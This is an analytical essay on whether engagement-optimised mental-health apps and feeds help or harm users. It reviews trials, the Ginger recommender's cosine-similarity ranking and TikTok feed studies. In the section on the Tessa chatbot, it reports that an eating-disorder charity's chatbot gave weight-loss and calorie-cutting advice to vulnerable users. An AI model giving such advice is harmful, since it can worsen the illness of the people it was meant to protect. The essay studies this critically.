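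Someone who has drunk in the same bar for years learns to associate it with alcohol. Later, the sight of the bar, a bottle or an old drinking companion can bring on a craving. There is quite good laboratory evidence that cues like these cause cravings. It is harder to show that a particular picture or message led to a particular relapse, because people come across many cues in a day and a craving does not always end in drinking.

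An app could supply such a cue by illustrating an article on relaxation with a glass of wine, or by suggesting a visit to friends who take drugs, as in the hypothetical case that Valentine and colleagues describe. But removing every mention of alcohol would also remove useful treatment. In relapse-prevention exercises, people often list their triggers and plan for them. Therapists sometimes present cues deliberately so that the craving fades or the patient can practise coping with it, although results have been mixed. The patient then knows what is coming and has someone to talk to if the craving gets worse, while a person who gets the same cue in a notification at home may have no warning or support.

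### A trial in which skills training increased self-harm

A large randomised trial gives better evidence that apparently harmless exercises can increase risk. Dialectical behaviour therapy is an intensive treatment that teaches people to cope with overwhelming emotions, and clinicians use it for people who harm themselves. Gregory Simon and colleagues tested a much lighter online version in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (JAMA, 2022).

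They randomised 18,882 outpatients at four US health systems. All had reported on the PHQ-9 that they had thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days of the past two weeks. One group continued with usual care. A second was also offered care management, in which staff regularly assessed their suicide risk by message and encouraged them to attend treatment. The third was offered online videos that taught four skills:

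- mindfulness
- mindfulness of current emotion
- opposite action, which means acting against the urge that an emotion creates
- paced breathing

A coach sent this group messages encouraging them to practise. Both programmes lasted up to 12 months, and the researchers followed patients for 18.

| Offer | Patients analysed | Took part | Patients who self-harmed | Rate over 18 months | Hazard ratio |
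|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | – | 162 | 3.1% | 1 (comparison) |
| Care management | 6,230 | 31% | 172 | 3.3% | 1.07 |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 39% | 206 | 3.9% | 1.29 |

A hazard ratio of 1.29 means that self-harm occurred at a 29% higher rate among people offered skills training than among those in usual care. This amounts to about eight more people self-harming per 1,000 offered the programme. The 97.5% confidence interval (1.02 to 1.64) only just excludes 1, which would mean no difference. For self-harm that led to hospital or death, the ratio was 1.34, but the interval (0.94 to 1.91) included 1. Across all three groups, 45 people died by self-harm. The abstract gives the usual-care rate as 3.27%, the same as for care management, but the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) gives 3.1%, which fits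 the number of events better.

According to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, Simon and colleagues suggest that such low-intensity programmes may have disappointed some patients and left them with less hope. Consistent with this, patients in both programmes who actively declined had the lowest risk, and those who started but stopped within three months had the highest. However, patients chose whether to continue, so those who were already getting worse may simply have been more likely to stop. Simon also notes that without real-time feedback, staff could not tell how a message had affected a patient, and thinks a team should stop contacting someone who finds the programme unhelpful. Another possible factor is that the patients were not seeking out such programmes, according to the Duke Clinical Research Institute.

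Others put more blame on the format. The Mental Elf suggests that separating four skills from the full therapy and teaching them without in-person contact may have made them less effective. Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon similarly distinguish between a failure of the therapies and a failure of the way the trial delivered them, in an editorial quoted in Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022). The trial cannot show which explanation is right because it did not compare the short course with the full one.

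A study clinician, not a recommender, sent the invitations, and everyone in the skills group was offered the same four skills. The trial is still relevant because mindfulness and paced breathing are also typical app exercises, and a developer might reasonably have assumed that they were harmless. How a recommender ranked the two programmes would also have depended on how it measured engagement. Skills training had the higher initial uptake, but care management had more long-term use. According to The Mental Elf, 17% stayed with care management for more than nine months, compared with 2% for skills training.

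### What app trials record, and whom they leave out

Most app trials could not have detected an effect like this. A recent one, *Efficacy of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Intervention for Adults With Anxiety and Depression*, had 168 participants. If they had the same risk as the usual-care patients in Simon's trial, about five would harm themselves in 18 months, too few to compare two groups. The app trial also excluded people at risk of self-harm and people with severe depression, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or substance use disorder.

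*Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental-health apps reported adverse events, meaning any worsening or injury recorded during a treatment or trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. In the 13 app groups with usable figures, 6.7% of people deteriorated. The odds of deterioration were somewhat lower with an app than without one (odds ratio 0.79), but the difference was not statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence that the apps did not make the average trial participant worse, but it offers little reassurance about people the trials did not admit.

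Trials of digital mental-health treatments often exclude people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Jaroszewski, Arcese and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusion of Participants with Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, examined 212 trials of digital cognitive behavioural therapy from 2005 to 2024. Of these, 163 (77%) excluded such people, and more than half of the 163 did not report how many they had turned away. The proportion was about the same in both decades. *Recruiting Young People for Digital Mental Health Research* describes an AI-driven trial that also excluded Australian students with psychosis, bipolar disorder or a high level of suicidal thinking. Researchers exclude these people to protect them, but anyone may download a product once it is on sale.

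Studies can include people at elevated risk of suicide. *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* enrolled people who were in hospital after a suicide attempt or with suicidal intentions. Participants also received ordinary treatment, including safety planning, and had to supply at least two emergency contacts.

*The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Taher, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 studies that addressed safety in some way, but eight of them had collected no safety data. The most common safeguard was to exclude high-risk groups. Six of the products were on the market, and all six came with information on who should not use them, but the reviewers found no evidence that anyone was still monitoring their safety. Of the 37 studies of self-help programmes for young people in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital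 mental health interventions* (Munir, Dallison and colleagues, 2026), only 12 described how they assessed adverse events and eight reported them as an outcome.

Studies can also miss harm because of how they count it. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* (Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 77 studies in which people with depression or bipolar disorder regularly recorded their mood. Only 15 reported adverse events, and they did so by counting dropouts, which misses anyone who got worse but kept going. From the pooled figures, the reviewers estimated that about 4% of participants had an adverse event and about 2% had a worsening of mood. They could not tell whether the monitoring was responsible, since both illnesses fluctuate on their own.

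### The Tessa chatbot

In May 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was closing its helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa as a resource for preventing eating disorders. When Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa, it gave her advice on losing weight. AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice* reports that Tessa told people to eat 1,000 fewer calories a day and measure their body fat with calipers. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, received similar answers and warned that such advice would promote eating disorders.

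NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that the chatbot would replace its helpline staff, according to Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Tessa's advice went against the organisation's policies and core beliefs (The Washington Times, 2023). About 2,500 people had used the chatbot, but Gizmodo noted that outsiders could not tell how many had received such advice.

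Tessa, a chatbot that researchers designed to help prevent eating disorders, gave users dieting advice. Michigan Public (2023) attributed this to AI features added later, and engagement optimisation was not shown to be the cause. The case is evidence that a product for a vulnerable group can give advice that is unsafe for that group, which may happen whatever its developers optimise it for. Many diet websites give similar advice, but it was especially dangerous here because people had come to Tessa through an eating-disorder charity.

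General-purpose AI assistants lack even that clue about who is asking. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) points out that a person with an eating disorder may present a goal that comes from the illness as an ordinary question about food or exercise, and the assistant may simply help. The paper also found patterns consistent with the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin, white women, which could leave other users with less protection.

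### Insensitive suggestions

An unsafe suggestion can make an illness worse or lead to injury. An insensitive one causes distress because it takes no account of something in the person's life, though it may do no lasting harm. Reminders of a former partner after a break-up are an example. For *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, Pinter, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had come across upsetting content about a former partner on Facebook. Some had done everything they could think of to remove the person from their online lives, yet Facebook still showed them reminders, often several times a day (University of Colorado Boulder, 2020).

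Pinter reports that Facebook suggested the mother of an ex's new partner to one participant as a possible friend. Another participant saw an ex's comment on a mutual friend's post, and a third was upset by an old beach photograph from a holiday with an ex, although the ex was not in the picture. The friend suggestion may well have reflected a real social connection, so predicting more accurately who knows whom would not have prevented it. The researchers recruited people because they had had such an experience, so the interviews do not show how common it is.

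A mental-health app could hurt a recently widowed man by suggesting that he plan an evening with his partner, even though the exercise might be safe for someone with his level of depression. In two of the studies that Astill Wright and colleagues reviewed, people with bipolar disorder found mood monitoring an unwelcome reminder of their illness. Whether a suggestion is only insensitive or also unsafe can depend on the user. A reminder of a death might only sadden most bereaved people but be dangerous for someone with suicidal thoughts.

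Preventing unsafe suggestions takes different information from preventing insensitive ones. A clinician can decide in advance that people with a history of mania should not get unsupervised sleep restriction, but could not have known that a beach photograph would upset one particular person. Users can report insensitive suggestions if the app lets them. They are less reliable at reporting unsafe ones, because a person entering a manic episode may enjoy needing less sleep, and a person with anorexia may welcome a lower calorie target.

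## What do mental-health apps optimise, and do patients get better?

Users cannot always tell when a suggestion is making them worse, so to find out, developers have to measure symptoms as well as use. Many studies measure only use. Hyllested Pedersen (2025), in *Pursuing clarity of purpose and generalizable research practices for mental health apps*, observes that researchers tend to assume that more engagement is good for people. This criticism comes partly from within the industry, since staff of Koa Health, an app company, helped to shape the work. Studies of the coaching app Ginger and of a large US screening website counted only completions, clicks and departures. Three randomised trials also measured symptoms, so they can test the assumption.

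### How Ginger chooses what to show

People get the mental-health app Ginger through their employer or health plan. Its library has "content cards", each with a meditation, video, reading or other activity that takes 2 to 10 minutes. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe three ways the app fills its recommendations page. People who have had a chat of more than 15 messages with a coach in the past 60 days get cards that resemble the chat. Everyone else gets cards that match their sign-up answers, except those who ticked only "Something else", who get random cards.

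There are two sign-up questions. One asks how the user feels, and the options are anxious, depressed, grieving, not motivated, overwhelmed, stressed and something else. The other asks which areas of life this affects, such as career, family or social life. Ginger turns the answers into recommendations as follows:

1. Six certified coaches went through 170 cards and marked all the sign-up answers that each card could help with.
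2. The developers combined the coaches' marks into a list of numbers for each card. In their example, a three-minute meditation gets 0.72 for anxious, 0.11 for depressed, 0.02 for grieving and 0.20 for social life.
3. The software describes the user in the same way, with 1 for each ticked answer and 0 for the rest. A person who ticks "Anxious" and "Depressed" becomes (1, 1, 0, 0).
4. It calculates the cosine similarity between the user's list and each card's list, and sorts the cards from highest to lowest.
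5. For variety, it then replaces a random third of the chosen cards with random cards from the same categories.

The calculation in step 4 is:

Similarity = (U · C) ÷ (|U| × |C|)

U is the user's list and C is the card's. U · C means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which gives 0.72 + 0.11 = 0.83 for the meditation. |U| and |C| are the lengths of the two lists (each the square root of the sum of its squared entries), here 1.414 and 0.756. The similarity is 0.83 ÷ (1.414 × 0.756), or 0.78. The table compares the meditation with three invented cards.

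| Card | Anxious | Depressed | Grieving | Social life | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson on worry and low mood | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Three-minute meditation | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Lesson on depression alone | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Writing to someone who has died | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The meditation ranks above the lesson on depression, although the coaches thought the meditation had little to do with depression. Cosine similarity compares the proportions of the numbers in the two lists and ignores how large the numbers are, so a card about depression alone would score 0.71 for this user whether its depression rating was 0.9 or 0.1.

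The sign-up answers don't include psychosis, bipolar disorder, substance use or suicidal thoughts. A man who has just stopped drinking and ticks "Stressed" gets the same ranking as any other stressed user. If he decides that neither list includes his problem and ticks "Something else" on both, he gets random cards instead of suggestions based on his answers. Ginger also offers therapy, psychiatry and assessments, and its clinicians may know much about him that isn't available to the recommender.

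The coaching chat contains much richer information. Ginger's second algorithm first picks out the important messages. A language model then converts each message, and the description of each card, into a long list of numbers known as an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software calculates the cosine similarity of every message with every card. Each card keeps only its highest score, and the cards with the highest scores come first. Here is an invented chat with two important messages:

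| Message | Card on talking to a manager | Card on falling asleep | Card on general stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic about a manager's emails | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Awake until four in the morning | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Highest score | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Average score | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The card on general stress would rank first by average score but ranks last by highest score, because the other two cards each fit one message closely. Ranking by highest score suits chats that cover several subjects, but a single message can then determine what the user sees. The message about being awake until four would match the sleep card whether the person lay there worrying or felt too elated to go to bed. A coach could ask which it was, but the algorithm only matches the message to a similar card.

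### More completions and clicks, but no measure of health

Chaturvedi and colleagues compared how often people finished the cards they opened. The data cover 14,018 adults who used the library between June and September 2021.

| Who or what chose the card | Times opened | Times completed | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation algorithm | 2,364 | 1,108 | 46.9% |
| Sign-up algorithm | 4,067 | 1,712 | 42.1% |
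| Random choice | 1,440 | 534 | 37.1% |
| Coach, as homework | 7,313 | 2,698 | 36.9% |

The conversation algorithm's rate was 4.8 percentage points higher than the sign-up algorithm's and 9.8 points higher than that of random choice. (The paper's larger figures of 11.4% and 26.1% are relative differences.) But Ginger did not assign users to the three methods at random. People who got the conversation algorithm's picks were already talking to a coach and were probably more motivated to finish things, while people who got random picks had told the app almost nothing. Chaturvedi and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of the algorithms from such differences between users, and they plan randomised trials.

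The last row of the table shows how completion rates can mislead. Cards that human coaches chose for their own clients were completed no more often than random ones. Chaturvedi and colleagues suspect that people found it tedious to scroll back through a chat to find their homework. A developer who looked only at completions might instead conclude that coaches choose no better than chance.

The company also had three coaches judge whether the algorithm's top five cards were relevant to each of 110 chats. Relevance improved as chats got longer. In chats of 10 to 20 messages, roughly the length at which this algorithm takes over, the coaches considered 39% of its cards relevant, compared with 17.5% of random ones. They could rate a card as not relevant, somewhat relevant or very relevant, but the scale had no option for a card that might be unsafe for that person.

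The study is reasonable evidence that people finish more of what these algorithms suggest, but it did not measure symptoms, so it can't show whether anyone felt better afterwards. Chaturvedi and colleagues also worked for Headspace Health, the company behind Ginger.

A much larger study has the same gap. Mental Health America, a US non-profit, offers free screening tests on its website, including the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. In *Personalization Strategies for Increasing Engagement With Digital Mental Health Resources*, Rouvere, Griffith Fillipo and colleagues (2025) studied 169,647 visitors who had completed the PHQ-9 and gone on to a short survey. Of the 72,694 who submitted the survey, 60% had scores in the moderately severe or severe range. About 44% of those who gave their age were under 18.

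The study was a sequential randomised trial, meaning that it assigned people at random at more than one stage. At the first stage, some visitors got a survey about their age and background, and others got the same survey with two extra questions, on whether they felt they needed to act and what they wanted to do next. At the second, the website varied the results page, which featured a few prominent links:

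- In the standard version, software chose the links that were most popular among everyone who took the test.
- In the demographic version, it chose the most popular links in the visitor's age group. People who identified as LGBTQ+ got links for LGBTQ+ readers, alongside or instead of these.
- In the next-steps version, the links matched what the visitor wanted to do, such as finding a treatment provider.

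Other versions changed the accompanying message. Tailoring the message to whether people felt they needed to act made no significant difference on its own.

The demographic version lowered the odds of leaving the site by 10%. Among those who stayed and clicked, it raised the odds of choosing a featured link over a general one by 90%. The next-steps version did not reduce departures, and it raised the odds of choosing a featured link by 25%. Popularity among people of the same age predicted clicks better than the visitor's own stated plans did. One reason may be that 36.5% of those who answered the question about next steps said they did not want to do anything, which gave the software little to match.

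A website optimised only for engagement would use the demographic version, because the extra questions drove some people away. Of visitors who saw the longer survey, 27.5% left at that point, compared with 25% of those who saw the shorter one, a difference of 25 departures per 1,000 visitors. But about 20 of every 1,000 visitors who saw the longer survey said they mainly wanted to understand and manage self-harm or suicidal thoughts. An engagement measure falls with the 25 extra departures but doesn't reflect the value of learning what those 20 people wanted. The PHQ-9 includes a question about such thoughts, but not about whether the person wants help with them now.

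The popular links for adults aged 25 to 45 included "I feel numb" and "I can't get out of bed". Such titles may make a depressed person feel understood, or they may give someone who ruminates more to dwell on. Rouvere and colleagues also warn that choosing links solely because someone is LGBTQ+ might imply that their identity is causing their depression, which would be insensitive even if the links attracted clicks. The researchers counted anyone who left the site or was inactive for 30 minutes as disengaged, which would include a visitor who closed the page to call a doctor.

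### Does more use bring more improvement?

IntelliCare is a set of 12 small apps, each built around one technique, such as scheduling activities, relaxing or challenging negative thoughts. Most take less than 30 seconds to use. A separate app, the Hub, can recommend another app from the set each week. Its software compares the person's pattern of use with data from about 100,000 earlier users to find apps the person is likely to use, so it optimises largely for engagement.

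In *Comparison of the Effects of Coaching and Receipt of App Recommendations* (2019), Mohr, Schueller and colleagues randomised 301 adults with depression or anxiety to one of four groups for eight weeks. The factorial design let them test app recommendations and coaching in the same trial. Half the participants got weekly recommendations, and some in each half had a human coach who sent two or three text messages a week.

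Recommendations increased use. People who received them had a median of 232 sessions, compared with 202 for those who did not (p = 0.04). In the first week, the group with recommendations used the apps slightly less, but in the eighth week it had a median of 29 sessions, compared with 17.5 in the other group. Recommendations had no statistically significant effect on how long people kept using the apps or how many they tried.

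The results for depression are harder to interpret. The statistical model found that PHQ-9 scores improved more over time with recommendations (p = 0.04), and Mohr and colleagues call the difference large. Their unadjusted averages look much less impressive:

| Average PHQ-9 score | Start | Week 8 | 3 months later | 6 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recommendations | 13.01 | 7.51 | 7.41 | 7.74 |
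| Without recommendations | 13.40 | 8.13 | 8.12 | 7.56 |

By week 8, the average depression score had fallen by 5.50 points with recommendations and by 5.27 without them, a difference of about a quarter of a point on a 27-point scale. Six months after treatment, the group without recommendations had improved more. Recommendations had no detectable effect on anxiety. These results are weak evidence of a small and possibly temporary benefit for depression. The comparison group got no weekly suggestions, so the trial did not test whether the software's choices were better than random ones.

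Coaching did not increase the number of sessions (the median was 215 with a coach and 218 without), although people with coaches tried more apps. Their anxiety also fell more, by a modest but statistically significant amount. A developer who compared recommendations and coaching by session counts would have kept the recommendations and dropped the coaching, even though only the coaching helped with anxiety.

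A more recent trial, of the chatbot app Limbic Care, increased use by a much larger factor. The app uses generative AI to take people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In its "guided sessions", the software analyses what the user says about a problem and recommends an exercise. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, randomised 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to the app or to a digital workbook that taught the same material. Both groups could use their assigned tool as much or as little as they liked for six weeks.

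| Over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 322 | 209 |
| Average times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Average minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Average fall in PHQ-9 | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Average fall in GAD-7 | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Reported any adverse event | 37% | 38% |

People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and used it for 3.8 times as long, an extra 45 minutes, but the two groups' symptoms of depression and anxiety improved by about the same amount. The workbook group's larger fall in anxiety probably means little, since that group started about a point higher and the two rates of improvement did not differ significantly. In a further analysis, the results for depression and for anxiety were each about six times as likely if the two products worked equally well as if they did not.

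McFadyen and colleagues had expected the app to do better, and they suggest that people needed more guidance towards its most useful features. Participants who completed more guided sessions improved more in anxiety and daily functioning, though not in depression. But they had chosen to do those sessions, and may have been more motivated or already improving. The researchers acknowledge this and present the result as a hypothesis for later trials.

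The adverse-event figures are reassuring within limits. Participants reported any new physical or mental problem, including infections and stress at work, and none of the reports met the international standard for a serious event. With 322 people using the app, a serious-event rate of just under 1% could still have gone undetected. Users could also rate their conversations, and marked only one of 1,222 as harmful. A therapist who reviewed that conversation considered the chatbot's behaviour benign. These ratings would miss advice that users like but that makes them worse.

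Both trials excluded many of the people most at risk. Mohr and colleagues excluded anyone with a psychotic or bipolar disorder, and anyone who had both a plan and an intention to end their life. McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others, drank ten or more units of alcohol a week, or used recreational drugs more than weekly. Researchers at Limbic, the company that makes the app, ran the second trial, and Limbic's therapists wrote the PDF workbook used for comparison. The company might have been tempted to make the workbook dull, which would exaggerate the difference in use. It had no such reason to report that its app relieved symptoms no better than the workbook, so that finding is more believable.

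### An algorithm that pursued mood instead of use

If use is a poor guide to health, developers could optimise for something else. The algorithm in StayWell, a 60-day text-message programme, was designed to raise people's ratings of their own mood. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) tested StayWell on 1,121 US adults between December 2021 and July 2022 in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*.

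All participants got a daily text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. One group got nothing else of substance. The other two groups also got a tip on most days, three hours before the question. The tips came from a bank of 192 messages in six categories, such as planning pleasant activities, tolerating distress and looking after one's body. For the random group, the category, the time of day and whether a tip went out at all were random.

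For the adaptive group, an algorithm chose which category of tip to send and when. Each morning it re-estimated how that person's mood ratings varied with the category and timing of the tips, the day of the week, their average mood over the past week and the messages it had already sent. It then picked the option with the highest predicted rating. If it predicted a mood of 5.8 after a morning tip on exercise and 6.3 after an afternoon tip on seeing friends, it would send the afternoon tip.

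| Group | People | Mood questions answered | Average fall in PHQ-8 | Average fall in GAD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive tips | 378 | 74% | 3.14 | 2.94 |
| Random tips | 377 | 76% | 2.50 | 2.10 |
| Mood question only | 366 | 81% | 2.66 | 2.18 |

The adaptive group improved most on both scales, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The difference in anxiety came close (p = 0.053), though the adaptive group had started with slightly worse anxiety and so had more room to improve. The researchers also removed 97 people from that group because a coding error had stopped them from getting the algorithm's messages as intended, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

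The people who got no tips answered the most mood questions, although Arévalo Avalos and colleagues had predicted that the adaptive group would. Those who got an automatic comment after every rating also answered slightly fewer questions than those who got one a third of the time (76% against 80%). Perhaps people tire of messages. Judged by response rate alone, the best programme would have been the one with no advice. Choosing it would have done little harm in this trial, since people in that group improved about as much as the others.

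After seeing the main results, the researchers divided participants by how depressed they had been at the start. Among the 403 with a PHQ-8 score below 10, which indicates mild or minimal depression, the adaptive group improved by 1.18 points more than the random group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 2.26, so the true benefit could be close to zero. The researchers write in their discussion that adaptive tips beat both other groups, but they report a significant difference only from random tips. Among the 546 people with more severe depression, who scored 10 or more, the groups did not differ significantly. Because the subgroup analysis was unplanned, a new trial is needed to confirm the benefit in the milder group.

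The algorithm may have had too little data to learn from. It built a separate model for each person, using only that person's data. Someone who answered 74% of the questions supplied about 44 ratings in two months, while the algorithm had 19 options to compare each day (six kinds of tip at three times of day, or no tip). Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest pooling data across people or running the programme for longer. They also note that missing ratings may have hurt the algorithm's performance. If people were least likely to answer on their worst days, the algorithm would have had the least data about those days, which were the most important ones.

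Mood is a closer proxy for health than completions are, but a better mood does not always mean better health. Facing a feared situation is an effective treatment for many kinds of anxiety, and it usually feels unpleasant at first. Software that learned from mood ratings from the same afternoon would tend to stop suggesting it. For a user with bipolar disorder, a run of mood ratings of nine could be the start of a manic episode, and the algorithm would count each one as a success. StayWell did not exclude people by diagnosis, so some participants may have had bipolar disorder, but the trial did not report their results separately.

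### What engagement predicts

Within a trial, people who use an app more tend to improve slightly more. Linardon and colleagues combined 13 trials of apps for depression and anxiety and found an average correlation of 0.16 between engagement and improvement. The correlation fell to 0.11 when they added seven studies that had reported only that they found no significant link, counting each as zero. A correlation of 0.16 means that differences in use account for under 3% of the variation in improvement. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a person who uses an app more than the typical user has about a 55% chance of improving more than the typical user, compared with 50% if use and improvement were unrelated.

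The correlation varied somewhat with the measure of use. It was 0.19 for the number of activities completed, 0.17 for time spent and 0.12 for the number of sessions, though the margins of error overlap. Of 42 tests that related some measure of use to changes in depression, nine found significantly more improvement with more use, none found significantly less, and the rest were not significant.

These are correlations among people who chose how much to use an app, so they have several possible explanations. Use may relieve symptoms, but people who are recovering for other reasons may also have more energy for exercises, and motivated people may both use the app and do other things that help. In the Limbic Care trial, people who spent longer than average with either product improved faster, which McFadyen and colleagues see as a sign that the exercises worked. The trial's randomised comparison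 is a stronger test because chance decided who got the product that people used more, and it showed no advantage from the additional use.

Symptoms can also drive use. Mohr and colleagues point out that using an app may reduce symptoms over weeks, while people return to it on bad days. In their trial, 100 more sessions were associated with a PHQ-9 score about one point lower at the end of treatment. If the two effects work in opposite directions, as they suggest, that weak association could hide a larger benefit for some people and, for others, a habit of opening the app whenever they feel awful.

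*Patterns of Skills Review in Smartphone Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Bernstein, Daniel and colleagues, 2025) reports on 26 adults with major depression who took an eight-week app course with support from a therapist. Total use was unrelated to how depressed people were at the end. But those who more often went back to earlier lessons finished with worse PHQ-9 scores than their starting scores would predict, by about a quarter of a point per return visit. The researchers had expected the opposite. The result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests they ran, and 11 of the 26 never went back to a lesson, so it may be due to chance.

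Bernstein and colleagues offer several possible explanations. People who were not improving may have gone back because they knew they needed more help, or because depression made the lessons hard to remember. People who were doing well may have been practising in daily life without the app. The study found no link between symptoms and the time people said they spent practising elsewhere, but with such a small sample it could easily have missed one. In any of these cases, a recommender that treated return visits as a sign of success would learn from the patients who were doing worst.

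Engagement may also help patients get better. Lee Valentine, a researcher on digital mental health, says in Orygen's *Mental health apps work, but we need to better understand* that people are unlikely to get the full benefit of even the most effective programme if they do not engage with it meaningfully. *The association between patient engagement and treatment outcome in guided internet-delivered CBT* (Hammerfald, Jahren and Solbakken, 2025) provides some support from ordinary care. Among 514 patients taking online courses for depression and anxiety, with weekly feedback from a psychologist, those who started more modules and completed more activities had better outcomes.

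One author of that study works for Braive, the company that provides the courses. The study included only people who had completed at least two modules, so it cannot show what happened to those who left sooner. Persistence in Hammerfald and colleagues meant getting further through a planned course of treatment, and an app can raise its session count without helping users do that.

Valentine's argument and the disappointing trials are compatible if people need a certain amount of use but gain little from more. Sixteen minutes with a workbook may have taught participants in the Limbic trial most of what they were going to learn. The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't rule out that both groups would have recovered just as well without treatment. Neither explanation gives developers a reason to maximise the time people spend in an app.

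If treatment works, some people will stop because they are better. For example, users of one sleep lesson might need ten sessions, then sleep well and delete the app. Another lesson might relax users for only one night at a time, so they come back for 40 sessions and still have insomnia. An engagement objective that counts sessions would score the second lesson four times as high.

A follow-up questionnaire can distinguish users who recovered from those who gave up. IntelliCare's researchers sent questionnaires three and six months after treatment, whether or not people were still using the apps. Developers who did the same could learn which lessons people leave because they no longer need them.

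## Do social-media feeds make ill people worse?

The app trials in the last section left out many of the people at greatest risk. Studies of social media have included some of them, and social-media feeds are the best-studied recommenders that rank items for engagement. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, describe how TikTok does this. The app opens on a "For You" page that plays an endless series of short videos, about 30 seconds long on average. The software learns from deliberate actions such as likes, shares, follows and searches, and from how long people watch, what they replay and how fast they swipe to the next video.

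Findings about social-media feeds apply only partly to health apps. Anyone can upload a video to TikTok, whereas someone at a company like Ginger decides what goes into the library, so a feed contains far more harmful material than most health apps do. A feed also gets much more feedback, because a person may see thousands of videos in a month but complete only a handful of exercises in an app. Feeds are good evidence of what engagement ranking can do with ill people's behaviour, but they probably overstate the harm it could cause with a small, reviewed library.

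### What TikTok showed people with eating disorders

The most detailed comparison of ill and healthy people's feeds comes from Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*. They collected the TikTok records of 42 people with eating disorders, 76% of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy controls. The records covered 1.03 million videos that TikTok had delivered over one month. The researchers looked for four kinds of video: appearance-oriented, dieting, exercise, and "toxic" eating-disorder videos, which resemble the pro-anorexia material that presents the illness as something to aspire to. The paper's abstract, quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, gives the excess in the patients' feeds:

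| Type of video | Excess in patients' feeds | Multiple of the controls' level |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance-oriented | +146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| Toxic eating-disorder | +4,343% | 44 |

The last figure is so large partly because healthy people see hardly any of these videos. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, later counted pro-eating-disorder videos in the feeds of 42 patients, apparently the same people. On average, a patient received 5,871 videos in the month, of which 39 were pro-eating-disorder, or a little more than one a day. If the ratio of 44 applied to that count, a control would have received about one a month. The two studies used different lists of hashtags, so this estimate is rough. Patients also varied widely. Half received 13 or fewer pro-eating-disorder videos, but they made up 20% of one patient's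 feed.

Patients liked these videos somewhat more often than controls did, but the difference was much smaller than the difference in what TikTok showed the two groups. In their 2026 review, Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the software was responding to passive signals, above all watch time. A woman with anorexia may watch a dieting video to the end because it makes her anxious about what she ate that day. She doesn't like or share it, but the software records 30 seconds of watch time and shows her another.

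This explanation is plausible, but the study does not establish it. Likes are only one of the deliberate signals TikTok uses, and a patient who had searched for diets or followed dieting accounts, perhaps long before the month began, would also have received more of these videos. The donated records are strong evidence that the two groups' feeds differed, since they don't depend on memory. But they can't show how much of the difference came from the software rather than the patients' own choices, because the researchers could not observe or change the ranking.

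The study's evidence on symptoms is even weaker. People whose feeds leaned more heavily towards the four kinds of video had more severe eating-disorder symptoms, but the videos may have worsened the symptoms, the symptoms may have led to more of the videos, or both. The later analysis of the 42 patients found no significant link between severity and either the number or the share of pro-eating-disorder videos. With so few people, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.41 or stronger, so it could easily have missed a moderate link. The Melbourne team scheduled a further study of TikTok users with eating disorders for August 2025 to August 2026, according to NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use*. Following the same patients over time could show whether changes in the feed come before changes in symptoms.

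In a 2024 study, patients said they found it much harder than controls did to stop using TikTok, yet the amount of use in their records did not differ significantly. A developer comparing only hours of use would have missed the patients' difficulty stopping. Patients also reported comparing their looks with those of people on TikTok much more often than controls did (a gap of 0.86 standard deviations). Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen patient would report more comparison than a randomly chosen control about 73% of the time.

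Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a combination of content, ranking and existing vulnerability drives symptoms, rather than social-media use in general. Patients spent no longer on TikTok than the comparison group, which counts against the idea that they are ill because they use it more. This finding doesn't show that the content made them ill, because showing that would require an experiment.

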